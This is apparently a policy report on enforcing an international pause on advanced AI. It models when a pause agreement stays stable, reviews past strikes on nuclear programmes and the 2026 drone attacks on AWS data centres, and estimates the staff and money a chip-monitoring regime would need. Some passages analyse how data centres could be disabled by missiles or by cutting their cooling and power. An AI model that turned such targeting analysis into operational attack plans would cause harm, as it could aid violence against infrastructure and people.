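Chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, and so doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power with which to catch up. After 24 months of compliance, it would need 5.74 months to catch up instead of 12, even though neither country's AI has improved.

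Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. A country caught cheating within the window ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught within the window reaches 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to find cheats faster to keep that chance the same, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At Gan's assumed cost, that buys enough monitoring to expose a secret project at an average rate of at most 0.0556 times a month.

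| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the pause will end before a new cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

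These dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has measured what cooperation is worth to either government or what a given rate of detection costs. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme has the same effect. Gan also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The model leaves out false alarms. It also treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first.

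In this model, even if monitoring were just enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. Governments that feared extinction from a single successful project would need to value the agreement far more than the governments in the example do.

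Restarting is also a dangerous way to punish a cheat. In Gan's model, if an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the underlying scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart during the first six months. The threat to restart becomes credible only once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if a slowdown collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement, and that a cheat could start using known but banned methods almost at once. The follower in Gan's model has no such methods, so the real window for cooperation under *Plan A* could be shorter.

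The window shrinks in Gan's model only because compute keeps growing, so it would stay the same length if governments also stopped adding chips. A raid or an airstrike would have a different deadline, because it would take away the cheat's chips instead of trying to stay ahead of the cheat. It could still work after the follower had overtaken the frozen leader, if the weights had not escaped and the AI could not yet defend itself.

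## What did it take to stop weapons programmes by force, and did it work?

No government appears to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project, but several have used force against nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes such attacks as relatively rare, and the five cases below are too few to give a success rate. They involve only three target countries, and Israel took part in four of the five attacks if, as most experts believe, it helped create the Stuxnet computer program.

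| Case | Preparation | Forces | Attacker's cost | Target's losses | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Years of diplomacy and planning | 14 fighters | Unknown | The reactor | Disputed | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | About six months | Eight fighters and support aircraft | Unknown | The reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the ruins and denied everything |
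| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009 | Several years | Programmers and spies | Unknown | About 1,000 centrifuges | Two years at most | Installed more centrifuges |
| UN disarmament of Iraq, 1991–98 | A war | Inspectors, with sanctions and air power behind them | $61 billion for the war, plus inspections | Most of its banned weapons and equipment | Lasting | Obstructed the inspectors |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | 15 years for the deepest site | About 125 American aircraft, plus Israel's air force | $2.0–2.3 billion for the United States | Three enrichment plants | About six months by one measure | Shut inspectors out |

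### Two reactors above ground

Osirak was an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iranian aircraft attacked it in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did no lasting damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in about two minutes while six F-15s protected them. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli leaders had tried to delay the reactor through diplomatic pressure while their planners prepared the attack, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid.

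Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was also above ground. Israel bombed it in September 2007, about six months after its spies obtained photographs of the interior. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria cleared the ruins, put up another building and denied that the site had ever held a reactor. It let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another reactor.

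The raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest success of the five. Syria had relied on North Korean help and could not easily have replaced the reactor alone. But civil war began in Syria in 2011, so nobody knows how long the raid would have delayed a stable, well-funded government.

### Did the Osirak raid slow Iraq down?

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts the view, common for years, that the Osirak raid may have kept Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. One reason is that the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium, the bomb material Israel feared it would make.

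In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein set it up in September 1981, three months after the raid, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). The same article quotes Richard Betts, a Columbia University political scientist, who sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq and thinks it may have sped Iraq up. However, Braut-Hegghammer also finds that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

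The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done without the raid. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, which is plausible for a ruler at war with Iran, the raid removed one way of getting it and probably delayed him. If he would have left the reactor under international inspection, Israel provoked the programme it wanted to prevent. Historians can find out when the secret programme began, but they can't establish whether it would have begun without the raid.

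Either way, the new programme was harder to watch. Inspectors and French engineers had access to Osirak, but inspectors largely missed the secret sites until 1991. According to the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, bombing can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Bombing may also halt work temporarily, but states with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. That would fit the difference between Iraq and Syria, though two cases are weak evidence.

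### Stuxnet

The computer program Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, so that they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The United States and Israel reportedly spent several years developing it, though neither has officially admitted this. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried it in on a portable drive.

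In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, most likely because of Stuxnet. American officials privately estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more doubtful, because Iran kept enriching uranium with the other machines and replaced the broken ones. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet did not kill anyone or start a war, but it spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and after that Iran knew what to look for. A hidden fault that ruined training runs might similarly waste months of an AI project's time, but only until the staff found it, and they would know far more about software than the operators at Natanz did.

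### Disarming a defeated country

Outsiders dismantled a country's weapons programmes more or less completely in only one of the five cases, Iraq, and they had to win a war first. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN and IAEA inspectors worked there until 1998 and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a weapon.

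Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after its defeat. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries driving away with uranium-enrichment equipment. That September, Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents about the nuclear programme. Inspectors looking for AI chips might well face similar attempts to move equipment and keep documents from them.

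The war cost the coalition about $61 billion. The inspections cost far less, but they relied on the threat of more bombing and on sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. Braut-Hegghammer argues that air strikes between 1991 and 2003 were largely ineffectual and that containment broke down. That may be true of the air strikes, but it understates what the inspections achieved, because by 2003 Iraq had no active weapons programmes left, although it had never convinced Washington of that.

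### Iran since June 2025

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was a much harder target than Osirak because it was inside a mountain. An officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies underground targets for the American military, began work on it in 2009, and a colleague soon joined him. They realised that the United States had no bomb that could reach the plant, according to the Pentagon's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025). They then worked with industry to develop one that weighed 30,000 pounds, and the work took hundreds of test shots.

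Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in on 22 June with about 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers carrying 14 of the new bombs, and a submarine that fired cruise missiles (Vergun, *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success*, 2025). The bomber crews flew for 36 hours without landing. They dropped 12 of the bombs, each with its own fuse setting, on two ventilation shafts at Fordow, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. But according to *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, most of the damage to the nuclear programme came from Israel's 12 days of bombing.

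Bilmes (2025), in *Costs of United States Military Activities in the Wider Middle East*, estimates that the operation cost the United States $2.04 billion to $2.25 billion. Interceptor missiles account for about nine-tenths of that. The American military fired at least 150 of its most expensive interceptors, about a quarter of its stockpile, to protect Israel, and fired others to protect an American air base in Qatar. The bombers, other aircraft, bombs and cruise missiles for the attack itself cost $177 million to $243 million. These figures leave out Israel's costs and the years spent developing the bomb.

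The Pentagon and the Israeli military both said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by years. Within days, Fortune (2025) carried a report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had put the setback at only a few months. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), American intelligence agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, about six months longer than the pre-strike estimate of three to six months.

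The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the time Iran needs to build one bomb or the time it needs to rebuild the whole programme. Iran could build one bomb from its existing stock of enriched uranium without restoring everything it lost, which would take much less time than rebuilding the programme. As of August 2026, recent satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or begun to rebuild its above-ground centrifuge factories, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The pause has therefore lasted longer than six months, unless Iran has a plant that nobody has found. But Iran's leaders could end it whenever they choose. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they could have a bomb in less than a year.

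A second and much larger war seems to have added little to the delay. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and fought for 39 days before a truce. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the American military's extra costs at about $40 billion, nearly 20 times the cost of the 2025 operation. It also lists the deaths of 13 Americans, about 40 Israelis and a reported 1,700 civilians in Iran. In May, Reuters reported that American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. The United States had mostly attacked non-nuclear targets, and few nuclear sites remained that it could easily destroy.

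Vilches Arguello reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, considered the strikes a major setback for Iran's programme, partly because they had killed people central to it. The institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that bombing can destroy know-how, though not knowledge. Bombing would probably destroy less of the know-how in AI, because more of it is in code and published papers.

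Iran has responded mainly by hiding what it has left. It has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that uranium is. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels.

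The attack also stopped inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing started the next day, when the inspectors had planned to visit. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran meanwhile kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, where it had planned a centrifuge factory deep enough to survive bunker-busting bombs.

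Diplomacy has not recovered the uranium either. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran still refuses to send the uranium abroad, as RFE/RL reported in *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Drones against data centres

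The 2026 war also gave the first good evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. In early March, Iranian drones struck two cloud data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power to its equipment, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that all three went offline and that customers lost banking and payment services.

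Cloud companies keep services running through a fire or a power cut by spreading them over "availability zones", separate data centres in the same region that back one another up. This backup failed in the Emirates because Iran put two of the three zones out of action at once, as TeleGeography explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

AWS expected a long recovery, but six months later it announced that it could not restore one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline after damage at several sites (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only in the lost Emirati zone. Other customers had to move their work to AWS data centres elsewhere (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*).

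A few drones therefore shut down large data centres for at least six months, about as much time as the 2025 strikes added to how long Iran would need to build a bomb. This comparison somewhat overstates the drones' effect, because AWS is a business with data centres in many countries and may have had little reason to hurry back to a war zone. A state that badly wanted an AI would work harder to repair the site, though its enemies would presumably attack it again.

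### How is a data centre different from an enrichment plant?

An ordinary AI data centre is a far easier target than Fordow because it is above ground and depends on a substation and cooling units that a modest warhead can wreck. CSIS puts the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile at $2.6 million. Firing 24 of them, the number in Bilmes's estimate for 2025, would cost $62 million, less than 2 per cent of the $3.7 billion it would cost to build the site in the Grok 4 example. Enforcers would also not need 15 years to prepare. The bigger expense would be defending against retaliation, as it was for the United States in 2025.

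A state that expected an attack could build underground. The Emirates are already considering it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But a data centre is harder to bury than an enrichment plant because it uses so much more power. The site in the example would have to get rid of about 130 megawatts of heat, so it would need large openings or pipes to the surface. At Fordow, the ventilation shafts gave the bombers a way in. Bombers might not need a way into a buried data centre, since they could destroy the cooling equipment and power lines outside.

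That would leave the chips intact, so the delay would depend on how long repairs took. With an average wait of 128 weeks for a large transformer, an embargo on electrical equipment could keep most of the chips idle for a long time. The owner might still run some chips on generators or move them.

Moving the chips is easier than moving a reactor but harder than moving uranium. About 32,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of the chips in the example, could complete the Grok 4 run in a year. In eight-chip servers, they would weigh about 520 tonnes and fill some 26 lorries at 20 tonnes each. A state with a few days' warning could probably move them, though satellites might see the convoy. The chips could not run until they reached another building with enough power.

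Model weights are a bigger problem than chips or uranium because they can be copied. A team that sends its weights abroad still has the original, unlike Iran when it moves a cylinder of uranium out of Isfahan. The AWS customers who lost their data had kept it in one place, and a team expecting an airstrike is unlikely to make that mistake.

The nuclear lesson that applies best to AI is that the length of the setback depends on how easily the target can replace what it loses. Iraq and Syria each lost a reactor that foreigners had helped to build, and neither replaced it. Iran made its own centrifuges, so it recovered from Stuxnet quickly. A rogue state that imported or seized its chips would be in Syria's position and might lose years, as long as the coalition controlled the chip factories and stopped smugglers. A state with its own advanced chip factories could start again, and one whose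 suppliers kept selling to it could perhaps recover within a year, judging by how quickly the Colossus 2 data centre was built.

An attacker may also lose information. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors no longer knew how much highly enriched uranium the country had. If a coalition bombed a declared data centre, the owner would probably expel the inspectors there and at every other site in the country, and nobody could then count the surviving chips. This is a strong reason to try an inspected shutdown first, but a weaker reason not to bomb a secret site in a state that never admitted inspectors, because there is less access to lose.

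### Giving up a programme by choice

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and then dismantled them around 1990, without anyone attacking it. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government was preparing to end apartheid and the country's isolation. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built the bombs. Inspectors could check its account because the government gave them production records and access to its sites. They compared the uranium that the plants should have produced with the uranium they found. The records had some gaps, but South Africa was trying to help close them.

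Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. It had been under sanctions for years, and two months earlier Italian authorities had seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American and British teams removed the most important equipment within a few months, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a war. But Libya had not come close to building a bomb, so it had less to give up than South Africa did.

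An AI project could also surrender its chips for inspectors to count. But no production record would account for every copy of the weights, so inspectors would have to rely more on the government's motives. The South African case is encouraging because the country's leaders no longer thought they needed the bomb. A government might lose interest in a rogue AI project if it believed that enforcers were stopping its rivals too.

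It would also want some assurance of its own safety. In 2011, less than eight years after Libya gave up its programme, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had made the deal. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

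## How many people and how much money would it take each year?

Enforcers would spend most of their money on wages, because someone has to be at every declared site day and night, whether or not anyone is cheating. In most years, they would not bomb anything.

Suppose 500 declared sites must each have one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times. A year has 8,760 hours, and an inspector who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them. Keeping one inspector on duty therefore takes five people, so each site needs ten and the 500 sites need 5,000. At $250,000 each, including pensions, travel, housing and office space, they would cost $1.25 billion a year.

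This illustration leaves out everyone who doesn't work at a data centre, and 500 is only a round number.

### How many sites?

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, but think only a small fraction of them have AI chips. The largest AI sites are easier to count, and Epoch AI's 2026 list includes more than twenty that exceed the 116,000 H100-equivalents in the Grok 4 example. If the true number is 25, and lowering the size threshold tenfold always gives ten times as many sites, there would be about 290 sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, 970 with more than 3,000, 2,900 with more than 1,000, and 180,000 with more than 16.

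The rule probably overestimates the number of small sites, since most chips are in a few very large ones. But the middle of the range looks plausible. China alone had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, so a world total of about 1,000 would not be surprising.

Governments could also reduce the number of sites. The MIRI draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities, and its technical body could order further mergers if there were too many sites to watch. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The low case below assumes that governments move every cluster under 10,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves about 300 sites. The middle case assumes a cut-off of 3,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves 1,000 sites, and the high case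 assumes a cut-off of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves 3,000 sites.

Small sites are expensive to watch relative to their value. Two permanent posts cost $2.5 million a year, which is 8 per cent of the value of 1,000 H100s but less than 0.01 per cent of what Colossus 2 cost to build. If moving a cluster of 1,000 chips costs a tenth of its value, or about $3 million, the savings from closing the posts cover the move in 15 months.

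### The rest of the staff

Factory monitors would count new chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The low case covers 20 plants, each with ten posts staffed around the clock to watch the gates, test lines, stores and scrap. The middle case covers 40 plants, to include memory and packaging, and the high case covers 80.

Chip tracers would track chips after they leave the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of enforcement with taxation, in which employers withhold tax before they pay wages and auditors look for underpayment afterwards. Tracers would similarly check buyers before a sale and examine the records later. If the world's stock grows at a steady rate from 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to the 200 million that *Plan A* expects at the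 start of 2029, it will reach about 37 million at the end of 2026. The year's increase of some 21 million equals about a million eight-chip servers of the current generation. If an average shipment contains 100 servers and takes 80 hours to approve, witness and record, the work needs about 500 people. The middle case triples that number to allow for smuggling investigations and audits of old sales, and the high case has 4,000.

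The three cases assume 250, 750 and 2,500 analysts in each of the separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. These numbers are guesses, because an analyst can study several sites at once and nobody knows how many leads there would be.

The number of interviewers needed depends on how many people know enough to build a frontier AI. In August 2025, Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 or 2,000. Scher and colleagues later counted 2,708 named contributors to six recent models and estimated about 5,000 after allowing for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If each interview takes 40 hours of staff time, including travel, preparation and the report, interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 110 interviewers. Interviewing 20,000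 people twice a year would take 900, and interviewing all 70,000 twice a year would take 3,200.

Interviewing the million or so employees of the main chip companies at the same rate would take 45,000 people. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead. They would also place auditors inside risky organisations, such as companies that used to develop AI and say they have switched to permitted work. The three cases include 100, 200 and 800 of these auditors.

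Verification engineers would maintain the sensors and try to defeat them before someone else does. The estimate allows one for each declared site.

The response force would be small because it would not include an army. About 90 full-time staff could carry out 100 challenge inspections a year worldwide if each inspection took 20 people two weeks. One hundred inspections is five times the MIRI draft's cap for any one country. The middle case adds ten regional teams of 40 to help local police with raids and seizures, for a total of about 500 people. The low case has 200 people and the high case has 2,000.

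Courts, lawyers, accountants and other administrators add a fifth to the staff in every case.

| Yearly requirement | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Factory monitors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Chip tracers | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Intelligence analysts | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Interviewers and auditors | 200 | 1,100 | 4,000 |
| Verification engineers | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
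| Response force | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Courts and administration | 1,140 | 3,520 | 10,400 |
| Total staff | 6,840 | 21,120 | 62,400 |
| Staff cost | $1.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Replacing equipment | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total cost | $1.9 billion | $6.5 billion | $18.0 billion |

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *Plan A*, expects monitoring hardware to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, 37 million H100-equivalents and their buildings would be worth about $1.2 trillion. To estimate equipment costs, the table takes 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent of that total and assumes that the equipment lasts five years.

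The number of round-the-clock posts matters more than any other assumption. If each site had two resident inspectors in total, as American nuclear plants do, the middle case would fall from $6.5 billion to about $4.1 billion. If engineers developed sensors that both governments trusted to replace one of the two posts, it would fall to $5 billion. Good AI engineers can earn far more than the assumed $250,000, but doubling the pay of all 1,000 would add only $250 million.

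The middle case also assigns more than half of the front-line staff to watching declared sites, which is the easiest part of the problem. Fewer than a tenth are analysts looking for hidden sites. Doubling the number of tracers, analysts, interviewers and responders would cost another $1.4 billion a year. That may be worthwhile, because Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. But more money would not prevent some failures. For example, another thousand analysts would be little use if a state's secret staff stayed loyal and its data centre was under a dam.

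### What do similar agencies cost?

The figures below are rounded and come from around 2024 and 2025.

| Agency | Yearly budget | Staff | Budget per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, nuclear safeguards only | $180 million | 900 | $200,000 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | $90 million | 500 | $180,000 |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | $130 million | 300 | $430,000 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $940 million | 2,800 | $340,000 |
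| US Bureau of Industry and Security | $190 million | 550 | $350,000 |
| US Drug Enforcement Administration | $3.2 billion | 9,500 | $340,000 |
| US Food Safety and Inspection Service | $1.2 billion | 8,500 | $140,000 |

Based on the budgets per employee, $250,000 seems a reasonable assumption. Even the low case would cost about ten times as much as IAEA safeguards, and the middle case 36 times as much.

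The IAEA does the most similar work, since it checks that states do not misuse equipment they are allowed to have. It is much cheaper because its inspectors visit and then leave. They spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, while keeping two posts permanently staffed at each of 1,000 sites would take 730,000. Cameras and seals can monitor nuclear material between visits because it usually stays in place for months. A computer can switch from permitted to banned work in seconds, so somebody has to be nearby until sensors can reliably detect the change.

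The chemical weapons organisation is cheap for a similar reason. Its inspectors have access to nearly 5,000 industrial plants but visit only about 240 a year. Sampling works well when each plant has a reputation to lose and no single violation would be catastrophic. The test-ban organisation relies on about 300 stations, many of them automatic, to detect nuclear explosions. A mature network of chip sensors might eventually work in a similar way, but it would need to be much closer to its targets, because a training run doesn't shake the ground for thousands of kilometres as a nuclear test does.

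The Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects American meat plants, shows that a government can put inspectors in thousands of private businesses. It covers about 6,800 plants with a budget below the low-case estimate. But its inspectors mostly work ordinary shifts and earn much less than an expert on computer clusters would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, would supply many of the chip tracers. It costs little partly because it is too small for the task. Its staff is smaller than the middle case has for factories alone, and it is responsible for far more than chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers got 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. At about $31,000 each, these would be worth some $20 billion, roughly a hundred times the bureau's yearly budget.

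Astral Codex Ten prefers the comparison with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax, and pharmacies that sell them, have to register with the government and admit inspectors. These rules do not seem to make the medicines expensive, since a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. The DEA branch that regulates legal medicines deals with about two million registered doctors, pharmacies and companies for roughly $600 million a year, or $300 each. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are far fewer of them.

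This is a good argument that the rules for legal owners need not be oppressive, but it is less useful for estimating the cost of stopping illegal ones. The DEA spends most of its money on illegal drugs, and people can still buy them in every American city. Enforcement against superintelligence projects would have to work better, because a government that can fight drugs for decades without winning might not survive one successful project.

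Businesses would bear some of the cost. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American government adopted several strict chip rules in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. Chip makers must check who their customers are, certify the customers' physical security and have an independent laboratory test the chips. Astral Codex Ten guesses that *Plan A* would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. That guess draws on estimates from the blogger, a chip expert and an AI model, which placed the industry between the 75th and 97th percentiles under the plan.

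The MIRI draft would charge the coalition's regular budget to the members of its Executive Council. If the United States and China split the middle case of $6.5 billion equally, each would pay about $3.2 billion. A government could recover its share through licence fees, as American nuclear and drug regulators already do. Spread over 37 million H100-equivalents, the full $6.5 billion is about $176 per chip each year, or $880 over a five-year life. That would add just under 3 per cent to a chip's $32,000 cost, which fits Astral Codex Ten's guess of "a few percent". The blog also reports that chip prices fall 30 per cent a year, a rate that would offset the increase in a month. However, the MIRI draft restricts research into better chips, so prices might not keep falling that fast.

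### One-off costs

Setting up the system would cost more than a typical year of running it.

| One-off item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and registering owners | 180,000 clusters, 40 staff hours each | $1 billion |
| Fitting sites with sensors and cameras | 0.5 per cent of $1.2 trillion | $6 billion |
| Moving small clusters | 5 per cent of all capacity, at a tenth of its value | $6 billion |
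| Adding secure devices to chips | 15 million chips, $500 each | $7 billion |

Together these come to about $20 billion. In a 2025 talk, Scher set the threshold at eight H100s instead of 16. By the same rule, that would double the number of clusters to register and add $1 billion.

Governments could postpone the secure devices, which do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof box around each chip, with a small processor inside that both sides trust to report the chip's location. The box could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. They think the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Workers would need access to every chip. The $500 price is illustrative.

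Buying the small clusters instead of moving them would cost about $59 billion, including the space to house them. The government could then rent out the computers, so its net loss might be much smaller. If Kokotajlo is right that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is already in large data centres that owners could declare, only 1 per cent would have to move, and buying it instead would cost $12 billion.

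The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. If a halt went further than the MIRI draft and confiscated every AI chip in the world, fair compensation could approach $1.2 trillion. The draft avoids most of this cost by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Owners might still sue over the lost right to train large models, and a court would have to decide whether that limit amounted to a taking.

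The budget doesn't include aircraft, warships or spy satellites, because governments would not have to build these from nothing. The United States already spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence and far more on its armed forces. Using this equipment for AI enforcement would take it away from other work, since a satellite photographing a suspicious warehouse can't photograph a missile base at the same time. Governments would also need money in reserve for actual fighting. The 2025 strikes on Iran cost the United States about $2 billion, a third of the middle case's annual budget, and the 2026 war cost about six times that budget.

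### What would the economy lose?

The enforcement budget is small compared with spending in the industry it would restrain. IRMI, which publishes research on insurance and risk, puts spending on AI data centres at 1.5 per cent of American economic output in the first half of 2026, up from 1.3 per cent in 2025. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at no more than 0.4 per cent of output. At 1.5 per cent of an economy of about $31 trillion, data-centre spending is $465 billion a year. The low, middle and high enforcement budgets would be 0.4, 1.4 and 3.9 per cent of that spending, and the one-off costs would equal just over two weeks of it.

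Enforcers could therefore pay for the inspectors without much difficulty, but a strict halt would end much of the $465 billion in yearly spending, which is a harder problem for a government.

The immediate effect could be a recession. According to Fortune (2026), investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the American economy's 2 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026. A halt would remove less than this, because the categories include software and research unrelated to AI, and because many of the chips are imported, so some of the loss would fall on Taiwan. But if half of data-centre spending goes on imports, stopping all of it would still cut American output by about 0.75 per cent, before anyone who lost a job or a contract reduced their own spending.

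A halt would free some of those workers and materials, including electricians and transformers, for other projects, though not at once. It would also free power. IRMI reports that building factories and warehouses costs over 46 per cent more than in 2020. A town that had planned around a data centre would lose the tax revenue from it. IRMI cites an estimate of $27 billion in state and local tax revenue from data centres over ten years, an average of $2.7 billion a year, which is more than the entire low-case budget.

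Investors would lose much more on paper. Scher compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures overstate the gap, because the first is one year's sales and the second is the value investors put on all of a company's future profits. American spending on AI data centres is a fairer comparison, at about 47 times the CFC figure before adjusting for inflation. Governments have probably never agreed to restrain an industry of this size.

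If a halt cut Nvidia's value in half from the August 2025 level, shareholders would lose $2 trillion, equal to about 300 years of the middle budget. This would hurt pensions and make people spend less, but it would not destroy $2 trillion of goods, because share prices reflect expectations of future income. By a common rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, or about $60 billion a year in this case.

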